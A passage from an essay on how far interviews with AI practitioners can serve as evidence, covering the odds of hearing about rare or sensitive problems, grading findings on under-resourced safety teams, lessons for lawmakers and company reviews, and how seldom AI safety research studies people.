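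Braun and Clarke also describe a study by Hennink and colleagues that supports a similar distinction. The study used 25 interviews, and the researchers had identified the common issues after nine. Understanding the less common and more abstract ones took 16 to 24 interviews, and some were still unclear after all 25.

### The chance of hearing about a problem

van Rijnsoever (2017), in *(I Can’t Get No) Saturation*, simulated interview studies and found that the sample size needed depends more on how likely each code is to come up than on how many codes there are. For a single problem, the calculation is simple enough to do by hand.

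Let *p* be the share of practitioners who have met the problem. A practitioner picked at random has not met it with probability 1 − *p*. If the researcher picks *n* people independently, the probability that none of them has met it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the probability that at least one has is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The interview studies in the review by Deng and colleagues had an average of 27 participants. If one practitioner in ten has encountered a given problem, a study of that size has a 94% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>27</sup>) of including at least one of them.

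That person must also be willing to talk about it. If only a share *c* of those who have met the problem would tell an interviewer, each interview reveals it with probability *pc*, and the formula becomes

1 − (1 − *pc*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If three in ten would tell, *pc* is 0.03 and the chance falls to 56%. The table gives the results for other cases.

| Have met the problem | Of those, would disclose it | 12 interviews | 27 interviews | 100 interviews |
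|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | 72% | 94% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 30% | 31% | 56% | 95% |
| 1% | All | 11% | 24% | 63% |
| 1% | 30% | 4% | 8% | 26% |

A typical interview study will probably miss a rare problem, and may well miss a fairly common one that people are afraid to mention. Stopping rules based on saturation don't help much. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* (2018) describes one proposal, in which researchers analyse an initial set of interviews and stop once several more in a row add nothing new, for example ten interviews and then three. If a problem comes up in one interview in ten, the chance that it won't come up in three in a row is 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 73%.

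The formula assumes that participants are chosen randomly and independently, which is true of almost no study of AI practitioners. Suppose the 27 participants come from five companies, and the problem affects everyone at a tenth of all companies and nobody elsewhere. The study then has only five chances to find the problem, so even if everyone is candid, the probability of finding it is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41%. Volunteers may also differ from people who decline. Those who care about fairness may notice more problems, while those with the most to report may have signed the strictest confidentiality agreements. The percentages therefore show how sample size and candour affect the chance of finding a problem, but they are not estimates for any particular study.

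If a red teamer accurately describes pressure from a manager, the pressure happened, however the researcher found her. When no interviewee mentions a problem, that is evidence that the problem is rare only if the sample was likely to include people who had met it and they were likely to say so. Suppose 35% of all practitioners have met a problem and 30% of those would disclose it in an interview. A researcher who interviewed 27 practitioners chosen at random would still have a 5% chance of hearing nothing about it.

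Interviewees can describe things that did not happen. If each has a 1% chance of doing so, a study with 27 participants has a 24% chance of containing at least one false report. An interviewer can reduce the risk by asking for dates, names and documents, which are easier to provide for real events.

### Grading one finding

Health researchers developed GRADE-CERQual to judge how much confidence to place in a finding from a review of qualitative studies. Reviewers start by assuming high confidence and lower it to moderate, low or very low if they have serious concerns about any of four components. Methodological limitations are weaknesses in how researchers designed or carried out the studies. Coherence is how well the finding fits the data, including cases that contradict it. Adequacy is how much data there is and how rich it is. Relevance is how closely the people and settings in the studies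 match those in the question.

One of the most common findings in the review by Deng and colleagues is that people responsible for making AI systems safe or fair lack the staff, time and authority the work requires. The review cites studies in which responsible AI teams were severely understaffed, leaders pushed back when the work would cost money or delay a launch, and some practitioners moved to other work that offered more resources. Applying the method roughly to this finding, without the study-by-study assessment of a full review, gives very different results for two kinds of company.

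| Component | Large technology companies | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Methodological limitations | Some concern: mostly volunteers describing their own lack of resources | Serious concern: staff surveys without anonymity, and reviews that needed the company's permission |
| Coherence | Minor concern: formal roles have spread, but the complaint persists | Hard to judge from so few accounts |
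| Adequacy | Little concern: many detailed accounts over six years | Serious concern: very few interviews, mostly on other subjects |
| Relevance | Minor concern: mainly Western companies and predictive systems | Serious concern: most of the evidence comes from other kinds of company |
| Overall confidence | Moderate | Very low |

Confidence in the finding about large technology companies should stay below "high", mainly because people in almost any job can believe they deserve a bigger budget. Nahar and colleagues' observations offer some support for the finding, since responsible AI hardly came up in the project meetings they sat through. But few researchers have compared what staff say with headcounts, budgets or the number of launches that a review has delayed. If those records matched the interviews, the finding would deserve high confidence.

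The available evidence about frontier companies is suggestive at best. METR thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied, but that could be because monitoring is difficult rather than because it was understaffed. Frontier companies may treat safety staff better than other technology companies do, because safety research helps them recruit and some of their leaders often talk about the risks, or they may treat safety staff worse, because they are racing one another.

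Very low confidence means that outsiders can't tell whether support at these companies is good or bad. A government could find out more by requiring each company to report how many people and how much computing power it devotes to safety, and by checking the figures.

### Using practitioners' accounts to write law

Deng and colleagues advise lawmakers to write duties that organisations can carry out, by tying each one to a specific stage of development or a decision that someone already has to make. They also want the law to build companies' capacity through trained specialists, internal reviews and a clear route for raising concerns. Finally, they want it to reward substance over paperwork. They cite Lauren Edelman's research on American employers, which found that personnel departments responded to anti-discrimination law with procedures that courts accepted as evidence of good faith, even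 where little had changed.

This advice may be biased because it comes largely from people whose employers would have to obey the law. A practitioner who calls a rule unworkable may mean that nobody could follow it, or that following it would be expensive. Companies have an interest in lighter rules, and their staff may sincerely favor them too after years of hearing how much compliance costs.

But practitioners do not all have the same interest. Deng and colleagues found that responsible AI staff often use the threat of regulation to get money and attention from their managers, sometimes before a law takes effect. These staff gain from strict rules, and a law requiring specialist posts would protect their jobs. Auditors in New York, who make money from audits, complained that the hiring law was too easy to avoid. So the advice to build capacity also serves the interests of some who give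 it, though it runs against the interest critics usually have in mind.

Lawmakers can deal with this by asking practitioners about the work and asking others how strict the law should be. An engineer is a good witness on when a team chooses its data, who could stop a launch and which records already exist. She has no special knowledge of how much unfairness a rejected job applicant should have to put up with, and applicants, courts and elected representatives have a better claim to decide that. If a company says it can't carry out a duty, a regulator can ask exactly which step is impossible and whether any competitor manages it.

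Making duties workable is not enough either. New York's hiring law requires auditors to do a simple calculation, and many were able to do it, but some used random numbers. A rule can also fit a company's routine so well that it changes nothing. The advice to look for substance is meant to prevent this, and Deng and colleagues suggest that organisations should have to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found.

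For example, a law could require a company to record every serious finding from its tests, who decided how to respond, what changed, and why the company left any finding unaddressed. This would respond to complaints from practitioners in many jobs that test results lead to no action. The company could still write the explanations afterwards, so a regulator would need to inspect some of the dated records and interview the people named in them. It would be sensible to try the rule with a few companies first, because the interviews show that something like it is needed, but not that it would work.

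Deng and colleagues also recommend rules that officials can revise as the technology changes. This is particularly important for duties based on interview evidence. A study may describe problems from two years earlier, and by the time a law takes effect, companies may be building different systems with different staff.

### Using staff accounts inside a company

A company should investigate when a staff member gives a specific, first-hand report that someone skipped a test, changed a result or came under pressure to approve a model. It shouldn't require a second witness first, because the next step is usually to look at a log. If checking a report takes two people a week and only one report in five is right, each real fault takes an average of ten weeks of one person's time to find. That is a small effort if the fault could have led to a dangerous release.

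A vaguer report, such as a feeling that the tests were rushed, justifies asking a few questions before starting a full investigation. Either way, someone outside the team should preserve the records and protect the person who spoke. Even if the colleagues she named deny the report, the log should still be checked while it is available.

Favourable accounts deserve less weight when a company decides whether a model is safe to release. Staff can confirm that they ran the tests as described, and a reviewer who interviews them separately may catch a false claim, but staff cannot know that a model lacks an ability that nobody has tried to bring out. Anthropic asked for this kind of judgement when it surveyed 16 staff about what a model could do after three more months of work on its tools. Even if every employee sincerely believed that a model was safe, the company would still need evidence from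 the model itself.

Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its safety policy, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the policy is good enough. Interviews are much more useful for compliance reviews, because staff know whether they carried out a step. If everyone follows an inadequate policy (an example of means–ends decoupling), staff may honestly report no problems.

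Even for compliance, Homewood and colleagues do not suggest relying on interviews alone. Their least demanding review uses documents about how the company intends to govern itself, such as its published policies and organisation charts, and includes no interviews. A more ambitious version adds internal reports and staff interviews, and the fullest also examines technical sources such as monitoring systems and code. A reviewer can then compare stated practice (the policy), reported practice (what staff say about it) and observed practice (what the systems recorded).

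Companies and reviewers can also make it safer for interviewees to disclose problems, so that silence is better evidence that a problem is absent or rare. If reviewers interview 27 people at random and one person in ten has encountered a problem, raising the share of those affected who would disclose it from 30% to 60% increases the chance of hearing about it from 56% to 81%. Doubling the number of interviews to 54 instead has the same effect. Written permission to talk to evaluators, confidential interviews and a firm rule against retaliation may well be cheaper than 27 more interviews.

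### How rarely AI safety research studies people

AI safety researchers seldom collect evidence from people. For *Whose Safety* (2026), Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten major conferences between 2020 and 2025. They identified 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. About 1.1% of the safety papers used human studies, compared with 10.5% of the ethics papers. Evidence from deployed systems appeared in 0.8% of the safety papers and 4.8% of the ethics papers. Nearly 94% of the safety papers relied on automated measurements.

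These figures probably exaggerate the shortage somewhat. The models read only titles and abstracts, so they would have missed interviews mentioned later in a paper. The ten conferences do not include the main ones on human-computer interaction, where researchers publish many studies of practitioners. And Silva and Oduro deliberately defined safety narrowly, in terms of highly capable systems and catastrophic risks, so most research on discrimination counted as ethics. But these choices probably don't explain all of a nearly tenfold difference. Since human studies include experiments with ordinary users, the share of safety papers that study practitioners must be even smaller.

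Bo and colleagues asked 93 safety and ethics researchers what kept them from studying people. Lack of time came first, followed by lack of funding and difficulty finding participants. One interviewee had to abandon a $300,000 study after losing a grant. Another estimated that a typical computational paper costs under $1,000, and had a colleague who wanted to go back to building benchmarks because a few months' work would produce a good result. Ethics approval causes further delays at universities, and many companies and nonprofits have no ethics board to give it.

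Some of the obstacles come from the research community. Several junior researchers had advisers who discouraged studies of people or saw no value in them. One woman in a theoretical group avoided such work because she thought colleagues would dismiss it as "woman research". Technical researchers rated methods for studying people as less useful than sociotechnical researchers did, and one technical researcher suspected that qualitative evidence was easier to manipulate.

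Researchers in every group still said they would value doing more of this research. The interviewees may have been unusually sympathetic, since people who agree to discuss human research tend to be interested in it already. Bo and colleagues mainly have in mind studies of how AI affects its users. Someone who wants to study the staff of a frontier company faces the same shortages of time and money, and also needs the company's cooperation.

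More studies would not necessarily mean better evidence. Bo and colleagues warn against "human-washing", in which researchers include a few people to make a study look valid without learning much from them. A company could do the same by adding reassuring staff interviews to a safety report whose conclusion it had already reached. Readers could guard against this by asking whether the company said beforehand which answers would make it delay the release.
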